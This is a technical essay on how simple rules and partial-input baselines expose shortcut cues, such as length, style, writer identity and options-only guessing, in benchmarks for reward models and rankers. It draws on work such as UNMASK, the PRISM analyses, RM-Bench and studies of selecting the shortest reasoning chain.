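GPT-5.5 and the rule of counting comparison methods could be right on quite different pairs, so a share of 88% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 gets 88% of its advantage by counting comparison methods.

Both ratios become unstable when their denominators are small. On RewardBench's mathematics items, the shortest-answer rule scores 93.5%, so only 6.5 points remain above it. Starling-RM-34B scores 85.2%, which gives it a rescaled lead of −128%, but that figure shows little more than that the model scored below the rule.

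The rescaled lead is also calculated as if a perfect judge would score 100%, which is unrealistic when labels are noisy. Two researchers ranked the anonymous cards in 50 of IdeaReward's peer-review pairs, and their agreed choice matched the label 88% of the time. If 88% is the practical ceiling, IdeaReward-Qwen's rescaled lead rises from 25% to 35%. But with only 50 pairs, the 88% estimate has a standard error of almost 5 points, and a model that learns reviewers' habits could in principle exceed it.

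## Which shortcuts do these rules miss?

If "pick the longest" scores 50% on a set of pairs, length alone doesn't predict the labels, but another cue, or length combined with something else, may still predict them perfectly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made this argument about natural language inference, the sentence-pair task described earlier, in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Other researchers had begun to treat a failed baseline as evidence that a dataset was sound, but Feng and colleagues objected that a dataset free of one shortcut may still contain others.

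### Cues that exist only in combination

Two artificial datasets show how completely a baseline can miss a cue. The first contains three copies of every item in SNLI, each with a different label and with its first sentence replaced by the name of that label. A model given only the second sentence gets the same text with three different labels, so it can't beat guessing, even though a model given both sentences can read the answer from the first.

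A baseline that saw only the first sentence would expose this trick, so the other dataset splits the cue between the two sentences. The first sentence contains one of the code words A, C and E, and the second contains one of B, D and F. Together they determine the label:

| First sentence has | Second has B | Second has D | Second has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | follows | neither | contradicts |
| C | contradicts | follows | neither |
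| E | neither | contradicts | follows |

Each label appears once in every row and once in every column, so one code word leaves all three labels equally likely, but the two together determine the label. On a dataset of only these nine combinations, a model that sees just one of the sentences scores at chance, while a model that sees both can score 100%.

Response ranking has the same weakness, because a ranker sees a prompt as well as the answers. In the earlier example of 100 coding pairs and 100 chat pairs, "pick the longest" scored 50%, although length and the type of prompt together gave the right answer 80% of the time. Adding the type of prompt to a small classifier as one more feature wouldn't reveal this. Such a classifier works on the difference between two answers' features, and both answers have the same prompt, so the new feature cancels out. The evaluator has to add a product.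 Let $\ell(o)$ be an answer's length, and let $c$ be 1 for a coding prompt and 0 for a chat prompt:

$$f(o) = w_1\,\ell(o) + w_2\,c + w_3\,c\,\ell(o)$$

$$f(o_1) - f(o_2) = (w_1 + w_3\,c)\,\bigl(\ell(o_1) - \ell(o_2)\bigr)$$

The weight $w_2$ has disappeared, but $w_3$ lets the classifier favour long answers in chat and short ones in code. However, someone has to suspect this combination first, and twenty features have 190 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three.

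Feng and colleagues also found a combined cue in the real SNLI data. Their classifier, built on the language model BERT, scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the second. It scored 74.6% with the second sentence plus the last noun of the first. By their count, adding the noun let the classifier solve 15% of the items it missed with the second sentence alone (4.5 of 29.9 percentage points).

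In one of these items, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun is "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training examples were about children smiling at a camera, paired with sentences about a child crying. The researchers consider the noun alone useless to a human reader, but that may be too strong, since people tend to smile at cameras. A model that answers this way is nonetheless guessing from one word of the scene, and a baseline that uses only the second sentence can't detect this shortcut.

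Evaluators also can't catch the remaining shortcuts by listing every possible one. The researchers point out that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based program that solves the task.

### Many weak words

A fitted classifier can find cues that are too weak to justify writing a rule for each one. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, using nineteen language model benchmarks on topics from causal reasoning to law. Within each benchmark, every question has the same few answer options, such as "yes" and "no", so any cue has to be in the question. The researchers trained logistic regressions on single words, pairs of adjacent words, and measures of readability.

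They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is calculated like the rescaled lead in the previous section, but with random guessing in place of the rule. On a balanced yes/no benchmark, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and 0.6 means 80%. The best classifier exceeded 0.2 on nine of the nineteen benchmarks and 0.6 on two of those nine, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning.

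Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested whether 44 language models of the time did better on the questions that the classifier had got right. Models from Meta and OpenAI did, but after correction for multiple tests both p-values were 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Those questions may also simply be easier for any model. The researchers call this part of their evidence inconclusive.

A classifier of this kind would score no better than chance on the nine code-word combinations. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so the best weight for each is zero. Adding pairs of adjacent words as features wouldn't help, because the two code words are in different sentences.

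### Asking a language model for candidate rules

*UNMASK* uses a language model to invent rules. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as one line of Python that returns true or false for any text. It doesn't see the examples' labels, so it can't tailor its proposals to them. A second model checks that the code matches its description, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates. On the language inference dataset MultiNLI, these steps reduced 625 proposals to 172 distinct patterns.

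The pipeline then runs every pattern on every example and uses Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a link to a label at least that strong. Next, it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false finds below 5% of the accepted patterns. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false find. Finally, each pattern has to pass again on the 30% of the data not used in the first round.

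The researchers ran this search separately on the six subsets of RewardBench 2. These are some of the patterns that passed:

| Subset | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Answer contains "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Safety | Prompt about personal information and a refusal phrase in the answer | chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Answer contains apologetic words | chosen | 25.5 |
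| Focus | Answer has more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Answer has section headings | chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Answer names a Harry Potter house | chosen | 3.6 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent, and a value of 1 means no link. The paper doesn't print the counts behind its ratios, but the following ones reproduce its figures for the phrase in mathematics:

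| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 12 | 2 |
| Without it | 43 | 163 |

The odds of being chosen are 12 to 2, or 6, for an answer with the phrase and 43 to 163, or 0.264, for an answer without it. The ratio of these odds is 22.7.

A large odds ratio doesn't imply a high score for the corresponding rule, because a rare phrase decides few items. Suppose the rule picks the answer with the phrase and takes half credit when both answers have it or neither does. On randomly matched pairs of chosen and rejected answers, its accuracy is

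$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_c - p_r}{2}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected answers that contain the phrase. With 12 of 55 and 2 of 165, the rule scores 60%. The shorter phrase "step by step" has an odds ratio of only 3.75, which matches counts of 15 of 55 and 15 of 165. It scores 59%, almost the same, because it is more common.

No length or position rule would reveal this cue. None of the four patterns that passed in mathematics concerns length. One plausible explanation is that a single model wrote most of the answers with the long phrase and also solved more of the problems, but the published results don't show which model wrote each answer.

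In Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic, the search and a simple length rule would agree. Of the answers with more than 300 words, 82% are rejected ones, compared with 75% of all answers in items with one right answer out of four. Combined with the odds ratio, that 82% implies that an answer of 300 words or fewer is the chosen one nearly 60% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance.

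The top pattern in Safety pairs a feature of the prompt with a feature of the answer, the kind of combination Feng and colleagues warned about. No rejected answer matched it, so the unadjusted odds ratio would be infinite, and the published 161 must include an adjustment for the zero. But apologetic words strongly predict the label even without the prompt, so a baseline that used only the answers would have detected a shortcut here too.

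The search can also raise false alarms. The researchers attribute the Harry Potter pattern to annotation noise, but a simpler explanation is that it matches correct answers. Ties has questions with many right answers, and one of them may ask for a Hogwarts house. A pattern tied to one question shouldn't pass again on fresh data. This one did, which suggests that either several questions concern the houses or answers to the same question ended up in both parts of the data. If answers to the same question were divided this way, the second test is also weaker than it looks for other patterns.

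In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. The researchers note that this could mean either that the subset has no surface cues or that their patterns can't express them. Every pattern has to fit in a line of code, which excludes topic, most of style, and anything that depends on meaning. Each prompt in this subset may also set a different constraint, so a useful cue might need a different program for each prompt.

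The RewardBench 2 search did not include any reward models, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful baseline "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". *UNMASK* tested whether two older classifiers trained on MultiNLI used particular patterns, by having a language model remove a pattern from a text without changing the text's correct label. These edits shifted one classifier's predictions for nine out of ten patterns and the other's for six.

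Of the ten patterns, the one with the highest odds ratio (10.0) pairs words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Neither classifier passed the test for this pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that a strong link in the data needn't affect a model. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it, because the test had only 27 edited texts and the average shift of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns that did pass.

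### What a model finds where a rule finds little

A search for patterns still doesn't measure how much a capable model could extract from the same text. Piercy and colleagues estimated this for six multiple-choice video benchmarks. They compared fixed rules, which use only the question and the options, with Gemini 3.6 Flash, first without the video and then with it.

| Benchmark | Chance | Best of five rules | Model without video | Model with video |
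|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

The rules score 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance, and the model without the video scores a further 10.8 points on average. The researchers therefore call the rules' score "a floor, not a ceiling", because it shows that at least this much accuracy is possible without watching the video but doesn't limit how much more is possible. On NExT-QA, the model beat chance by twenty points while the rules beat it by only three, so an evaluator using only the rules would probably have looked no further.

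Even as a lower bound on what shortcuts can score, the reported figures are slightly too high, because the researchers reported only the best of five rules on each benchmark. The rules pick the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one least like the others, and the one most like the others, and the winning rule can differ from benchmark to benchmark. If the five rules were independent and no better than chance, the best of them would still average almost 2 points above chance on the 868 questions of QBench-Video, which accounts for most of the 2.9 points reported. On EgoSchema, the same calculation explains only about 2 of the 9.7 points.

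The model's further lead does not consist entirely of shortcuts either. A model can rule out options that make no sense in the real world, or it may have seen the questions during training, and Piercy and colleagues decline to say how much each contributes. The lead also varies, and on Perception Test it is 2.1 points on 454 questions, which is too small to show that the model found anything the rule did not.

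The order of the options seems harmless in all six benchmarks. In one test, the model had to pick a letter after seeing the video but not the question or the options. It scored within 2.5 points of chance every time. Shuffling the options changed its normal score by at most 1.3 points. So an evaluator who checked only for position would have found nothing wrong with EgoSchema, where the model scores 47.6% without the video.

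A baseline can also fail because of the scoring code rather than the benchmark's content. QBench-Video's official code accepts only a bare letter, and on one run without the video the model put 562 of its 868 answers in brackets. The official code gave that run 17.3%, less than half the score expected by chance. With code that accepted the brackets, the same answers scored 50.8%. A score far below chance on a partial-input test is therefore a reason to read some of the raw output before drawing any conclusion.

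For response ranking, the equivalent test gives an AI judge the candidate answers without the prompt. Again, a high score alone wouldn't prove that the answers contain a shortcut, since the judge may have spotted a factual error that it could recognize without the prompt.

### Who wrote the answer

Some cues are hard to write as a program, even for someone who knows about them. One is the identity of the model that wrote an answer, which shows in many small habits of wording and layout.

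Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings described earlier, whose answers come from 21 models. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from 5. This let them compare how well the reward model did on each pair with and without that pair in its training data. They then trained a small network to predict those results from which models wrote the answers, the gap between the user's ratings, and dozens of text features. The reward models themselves never received the names of the models that wrote the answers.

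The table gives the average size of each group's contribution to the predictions, on the paper's own scale.

| What differs between the two answers | Pairs seen in training | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote them | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Gap between the user's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Which model wrote an answer mattered most, ahead of the answer's length and complexity. The reward models ranked the 21 answering models much as the users did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. They did worst on unseen pairs in which a user had preferred an answer from one of the less popular models. A reward model that had learned which models usually win would be expected to show this pattern, because that shortcut works on average but fails when a weaker model gives the better answer.

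These are associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge, and the design of PRISM may inflate the writer's share. After the first turn of a conversation, both answers come from the same model, which makes them harder for any ranker to tell apart. The difficulty of the pair may therefore account for part of the share attributed to the writer. The reward models were also small, with one billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with three-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

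Larger reward models show a related sensitivity. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five, including the then leader on RewardBench 2, and found that they systematically reward or penalise text according to how closely it resembles the style of particular language models. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations could reduce the effect of length but did not work well for style, which suggests that the style cue is spread over many features and that no one-line rule would capture it.

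An experiment with shopping agents provides the causal evidence that the PRISM analysis lacks. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) trained language models on pairs of products from invented sources, where the product labelled better was always the one that met the buyer's requirements. Even with these correct labels, when one source supplied the better product more often, the models came to favour that source between products that met the requirements equally well. Models trained on balanced data picked each source about half the time. However, the text named the sources, whereas a reward model has to infer the writer from style.

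An evaluator who knows which model wrote each answer can test whether authorship gives the answer away, without defining any model's style. The evaluator uses half of the prompts to rank the models by how often their answers win, then always picks the higher-ranked model's answer on the other half. If this source rule scores 70%, a ranker that only recognised which model wrote each answer could score about as well. Pairs in which the same model wrote both answers are a cleaner test of the ranker, because the source rule ties on them.

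Verhoeven and colleagues also recommend building benchmarks from models whose answers the ranker did not train on. Their second dataset, Community Alignment, shows that controlling which model writes the answers isn't enough on its own. One model wrote all of its answers, so the writer's identity could not be a cue, but the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from one group of users. Nearly all of those users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which supplied 13% of participants. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics that would explain the gap.

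## When is a high score for a simple rule not a fault in the benchmark?

A simple rule can score high on a sound benchmark because good answers tend to have the cue it relies on. An evaluator who then discards the benchmark, or subtracts the cue from the scores, loses real information about answer quality.

### The shortest of several attempts

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of words, before they answer. Developers can have such a model attempt a problem many times, and they commonly use a reward model to choose which attempt to keep. The length of the working is often a good guide to which one to keep.

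Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open models attempt each of 288 questions 20 times. Ninety were problems from mathematics competitions, and 198 were graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond. The researchers compared keeping the attempt with the shortest working, the longest, and a random one. They left out attempts that hit the length limit before finishing, which would probably have made the long ones look even worse. The chance level here is the accuracy of a random attempt. On the mathematics problems, the results were:

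| Model | Random attempt | Longest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 47.7% | 28.9% | 63.4% |
| R1-32B | 55.5% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% | 56.7% | 71.1% |
| R1-670B | 78.2% | 58.9% | 83.3% |

With 90 problems, the score of a random pick has a standard deviation of up to 5 points, so the 2-point gain for QwQ-32B could be luck. The 16-point gain for LN-Super-49B is too large to be luck. The effect was smaller on the science questions, ranging from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 0.4.

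Preferring the shorter attempt works only among attempts at the same problem. R1-32B's correct attempts at the hardest third of the mathematics problems averaged 14,400 tokens, more than its wrong attempts at the easiest third (13,700). On the hardest third of the science questions, correct attempts were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models.

Pooling different problems makes the rule look better than it is. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *First Finish Search*, proposed running several attempts at once and keeping whichever finishes first. They assumed that the lengths of correct and wrong attempts follow two bell curves, whose heights at length $x$ are $c(x)$ and $w(x)$. If a share $\alpha$ of all attempts is correct, an attempt of length $x$ is correct with probability

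$$\frac{\alpha\,c(x)}{\alpha\,c(x) + (1-\alpha)\,w(x)}$$

For R1-32B, correct attempts averaged 7,200 tokens and wrong ones 15,400. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $x = 0$, the formula gives 92%, but when only the shortest of four attempts was kept, the model scored between 46.7% and 80.0% on three sets of competition problems. The gap arises partly because no real attempt has length zero, and partly because the two averages pool all the problems, so many of the short attempts are at easy problems that the model would usually get right anyway.

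Among attempts at the same problem, longer working is often a sign of wrong turns. *Re² (2026)* sampled 128 attempts per problem and traced the longer ones to early mistakes from which the model rarely recovered. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to map each attempt as a graph and mark the abandoned steps. Across ten models, the share of abandoned steps predicted correctness more consistently than length did.

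They also cut off some of DeepSeek R1's wrong attempts at the last abandoned branch and let the model continue from there. The continuations reached the right answer 9.7% of the time with that branch left in and 23.8% of the time with it deleted. So length seems to be a rough count of failed branches, and those branches make a right answer less likely.

However, the relationship between length and accuracy can reverse. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty tested eight models and found that all of them did better on easy problems when their attempts were shorter. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long attempts and only 22% of its short ones. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, it scored 40.0% when the shortest of its eight attempts was kept and 83.3% when the longest was kept. *To Think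 or Not to Think* (2026) found that on questions a model sometimes solves, accuracy peaks near or just below the average length of its correct attempts and falls on both sides. An evaluator therefore has to run the rule separately for each model.

### A competitor for the reward model

When the shortest attempt is usually right, a high score for picking it isn't a sign that the labels have leaked. One model wrote all the attempts, so length can't be used to identify the writer, and the label depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on an annotator's taste. The rule needs no labels, so a developer could use it on new problems. A reward model takes computing time, so it is worth using only if it does better than the rule.

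Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, made this comparison for a verifier, a model trained to recognise correct attempts. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, made 32 attempts at each problem. Each Countdown problem requires a calculation that reaches a target from four given numbers, and GSM8K contains school word problems. The scores cover only problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

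| Way of choosing | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest attempt | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Verifier | 96.9% | 76.5% |

On Countdown, the verifier beats a random pick by 41 points, but the shortest-attempt rule also beats a random pick by 31. On GSM8K, the strongest simple rule is to take the most common answer, and the verifier's lead over that rule is within noise.

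Korman concludes that the verifier's advantage is not a length artifact. A lead over the rule of picking the shortest attempt doesn't normally show that, but on Countdown it nearly does. The shortest attempt is wrong on 13.1% of the problems and the verifier leads by 10 points, so the verifier must be right on at least 76% of the problems the rule gets wrong. For GSM8K, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 22%.

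Whether a high score is a fault also depends on the benchmark's purpose. If the benchmark is meant to test whether a reward model can find the faulty step in a proof, length is still a shortcut, no matter how reliably it predicts correctness.

### Guessing the missing question

A high score from a partial-input baseline can also be mistaken for a fault in the benchmark. In multiple-choice tests, a model that sees only the options may score well because it has inferred the question from them.

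*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve language models on three benchmarks, giving them the options without the questions. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. Letting the models reason first improved these scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

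The researchers then read the models' reasoning to find out how they had chosen. Written reasoning may not reflect what actually led to an answer, so they ran three checks first. The models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. GPT-5 could identify a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted a cue, such as a duplicated option, the models mentioned it in their reasoning.

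The first check provides weak support, because a model that chose by a shortcut and justified its choice afterwards would also keep its answer. The researchers seem right to treat the reasoning as soft evidence.

One researcher read 180 pieces of reasoning from three models on ARC and sorted the strategies into five types: recalling facts, ruling out false options, noticing what the options had in common, guessing the question, and shallow reasoning, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the pieces, with 93% agreement. Shallow reasoning was more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

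The researchers checked whether each question a model guessed had the same meaning as the real one. On ARC, it did in 83% of the cases where the model picked the right option and 9% of the cases where it didn't. On MMLU, a test of college subjects, the figures were 77% and 13%. This fits the idea that the models worked out the question and then answered it. But a model could also pick the right option by luck or by a shortcut and then invent a question to suit it, and that question will often be close to the real one.

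Changing an item can give firmer evidence. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model no longer answered correctly.

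The BenchMarker toolkit automates the comparison of questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The toolkit flags a shortcut only if the models pick the right option and an AI judge decides that the guessed question differs from the real one. GPT-5, the best judge tested, agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 items. A judge that called every item sound would have agreed with them on 64%.

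On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the extra condition lowers the apparent share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that accuracy without the question overstates how common shortcuts are. That conclusion is convincing, but 6% may be too low. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so a model may have remembered some of the questions instead of inferring them. Removing the flagged items from all twelve benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged, which suggests that the shortcuts in those items had little effect on comparisons between models.

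In response ranking, the equivalent check would be to hide the prompt from an AI judge, ask it to choose an answer, and then ask it to guess the prompt. The prompt will often be easy to guess, since an answer about boiling eggs, for example, tends to repeat what the person asked. So a judge that does nearly as well without the prompt may still be judging the answers properly.

### When matching words is the task

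Sometimes a simple rule is a correct method for part of a benchmark. In *Rank, Don't Regress*, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a small model to find the item on a web page that an instruction refers to, such as a link or a search box. Their test has 304 instructions in Urdu, and a typical page has 25 items. For comparison, they used a rule that looks for the item whose text matches the words quoted in the instruction.

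| Instructions | Number | String matching | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the item's full text | 155 | 84.5% | 80.6% |
| Do not quote the full text | 149 | 30.2% | 65.8% |
| All | 304 | 57.9% | 73.4% |

When an instruction says to click the link with a particular headline, a person would also match the headline, so the rule's score of 84.5% is not evidence of a fault in the benchmark. The ranker gets only six fewer of these items right than the rule does, and it leads by 53 items on the other instructions.

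The overall scores depend on the share of each kind of instruction in the test. If about 90% of the instructions quoted the full text, the rule and the ranker would tie at 79%, and a reader might conclude that the ranker had learned only to match words.

Of the 149 instructions that don't quote the full text, 101 give a position, such as "the fourth link". String matching gets one of these right and the ranker gets 50. The published percentages imply that string matching gets 44 of the remaining 48 right and the ranker gets all of them. Nearly all of the ranker's lead comes from instructions that give a position.

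A simple counting rule should also solve nearly all of those instructions. Khan and Khan generated them by counting items in the order of the page's code, so a program can read the number and count the same way. Combined with string matching, this rule would score about 91% overall, well above the ranker's 73.4%, even though the ranker has learned more than string matching.

The same split makes sense in response ranking. If a prompt asks for an answer of under fifty words, counting words is part of judging the responses, and a length rule should do well. An evaluator can score those prompts separately from the ones that leave the length open.

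### Do longer answers win because they say more?

When the prompt sets no length limit, it is harder to tell whether a high score for a length rule is a fault in the benchmark. AlpacaEval's developers took the success of their "longest" rule as a sign of bias in the human annotators. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that longer answers tend to win because they contain more information.

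They divide the quality of an answer into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information, which usually grows with length. To test the second part, they had GPT-4 write and then judge concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same prompts. The detailed answers won most often and the concise ones least. Ten reward models all gave the same order, with average scores of 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones.

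In the next test, repeating the text three times made answers longer without adding information. The repeated version lost to the original more often than it won, so GPT-4 evidently doesn't favor length alone. But repetition is an obvious defect, and a judge that detects it might still favor answers with smoother padding.

Hu and colleagues' measure of information is also weak. They use conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the words are given the prompt, and in their data it rises with word count. An irrelevant but surprising sentence would raise it too, so it can't distinguish an answer that gives more information from one that only has more words.

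The opposing view is that length should not count towards the score. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdicts partly from the difference in length between the chatbot's answer and the reference answer. Dropping the length term gives an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if the two answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate agrees better with human preferences than the raw win rate does. But the correction removes the effect of length whatever its cause, so a chatbot whose extra paragraphs were useful may lose credit along with one that padded its answers.

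Their own alternative, AdapAlpaca, has much the same drawback because it compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. If one chatbot gives five useful tips and another gives three, the longer answer is compared with a longer reference, so the first chatbot gets little credit for the extra two tips.

There is still a good reason to correct for length. Hu and colleagues raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70% by changing only the prompt, which they designed to make answers both fuller and better. Without a correction, a chatbot can therefore rise on a leaderboard through a change of instructions, even if the model is no better. But neither correction can show whether the labels were biased.

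### Holding the content fixed

To find out, an evaluator can change the cue, keep the content the same, and collect new labels. For length, an editor could rewrite an answer with the same facts in twice as many words, and new annotators could compare the two versions. If they have no preference, length was standing in for content. If they prefer the longer version, and it isn't simply clearer, they are rewarding length itself, and some of the rule's score comes from their bias. (Such counterfactual pairs can test a ranker as well.)

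Changing some cues also changes which answer is right. If a link's text no longer matches the headline in the instruction, it is no longer the link the person asked for. An answer that grows from forty words to sixty no longer meets a limit of fifty. In these cases, a rule that uses the cue is a proper way to solve the item.

Among several attempts at a problem, shorter working tends to accompany correct answers but doesn't make them correct, because adding filler to a finished attempt doesn't change its final answer. The same is true of RewardBench's mathematics items. The shorter solution is nearly always the right one, but padding a correct reference solution wouldn't make it wrong. When the content is held fixed, a bias towards short answers is therefore unjustified in both cases, so this test doesn't distinguish them.

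When one model writes all the attempts, the link between length and correctness comes from how that model solves problems, so it should hold for the same model on similar new problems. In RewardBench, the link may reflect little more than the contrast between terse reference solutions and GPT-4's wordier ones. To check, an evaluator can run "pick the shortest" on pairs in which one model wrote both the correct and the faulty solution. If the rule's score falls to about 50% on those pairs, its high score on the original pairs came mostly from the difference between the writers.

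## Does a ranker that beats the rule ignore length itself?

A ranker that beats the rule may still prefer long answers, even on a benchmark where "pick the longest" scores 50% and length therefore doesn't predict the labels. That preference lowers its overall score, and in that score a length bias looks the same as weaker ranking ability.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs in which the longer answer is better and 100 in which the shorter one is. A ranker with no preference for length gets 80 right in each group. If it then gains a preference for longer answers that reverses a quarter of its choices of the shorter answer, it corrects 5 of its 20 mistakes in the first group but makes 20 new ones in the second, where it had correctly chosen the shorter answer 80 times.

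| Ranker | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference for length | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same ranker with a preference for length | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| A weaker ranker with no preference | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

In general, if the ranker's accuracy without the preference is $q$ and the preference overturns a share $t$ of its verdicts for the shorter answer, its overall accuracy becomes

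$$q - t\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The last two rankers in the table both beat the length rule by 22.5 points. An evaluator can tell them apart by scoring the two groups separately, as with the two Gemma reward models earlier. But the answers in ordinary pairs also differ in content, and the ranker may prefer the longer answer for its content rather than its length. A better test changes an answer's length or style while keeping the substance as constant as possible.

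### The RM-Bench grid

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, built from 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a ranker couldn't tell them apart by recognizing the writer. For general knowledge, the researchers had the model insert factual errors into a correct answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one right and one wrong.

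Each answer comes in three styles. The original is detailed and has Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. Crossing three right answers with three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. This is how often one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, preferred the right answer on the general-knowledge prompts:

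| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Right, detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

In the three cells below the diagonal, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and the average accuracy is 93.3% ("easy"). On the diagonal, where the styles match, accuracy is 72.1% ("normal"). Above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, it is 18.6% ("hard"). A rule that always picks the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones, and about 50% over the whole grid, so style doesn't give the answer away in the benchmark as a whole.

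The model can usually detect the error, since it scores the concise right answer above the concise wrong one 83.6% of the time. But when the wrong answer grows from about 40 tokens to about 400, the model nearly always scores it above the same right answer. In one of the paper's examples, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66.

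However, low hard accuracy doesn't measure only a preference for length. A detailed answer with one error may tell the reader more than a single correct sentence, and some people would prefer it. Liu and colleagues chose to put correctness first, which is easier to defend in mathematics, where one mistake can invalidate the whole solution. The grid also doesn't separate length from formatting. In the safety items, correct answers average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without it, a bigger difference than formatting marks alone would probably make.

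### Scores then and now

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is below chance. The results table lists that figure for this model alone, although the abstract attributes it to state-of-the-art models in general. Nemotron-340B-Reward, for example, scored 56.1%.

That result is now out of date. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reproduces newer scores from the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models trained on millions of curated preference pairs. The table compares two of these models with three that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024.

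| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| The same, with a 40-million-pair training set | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

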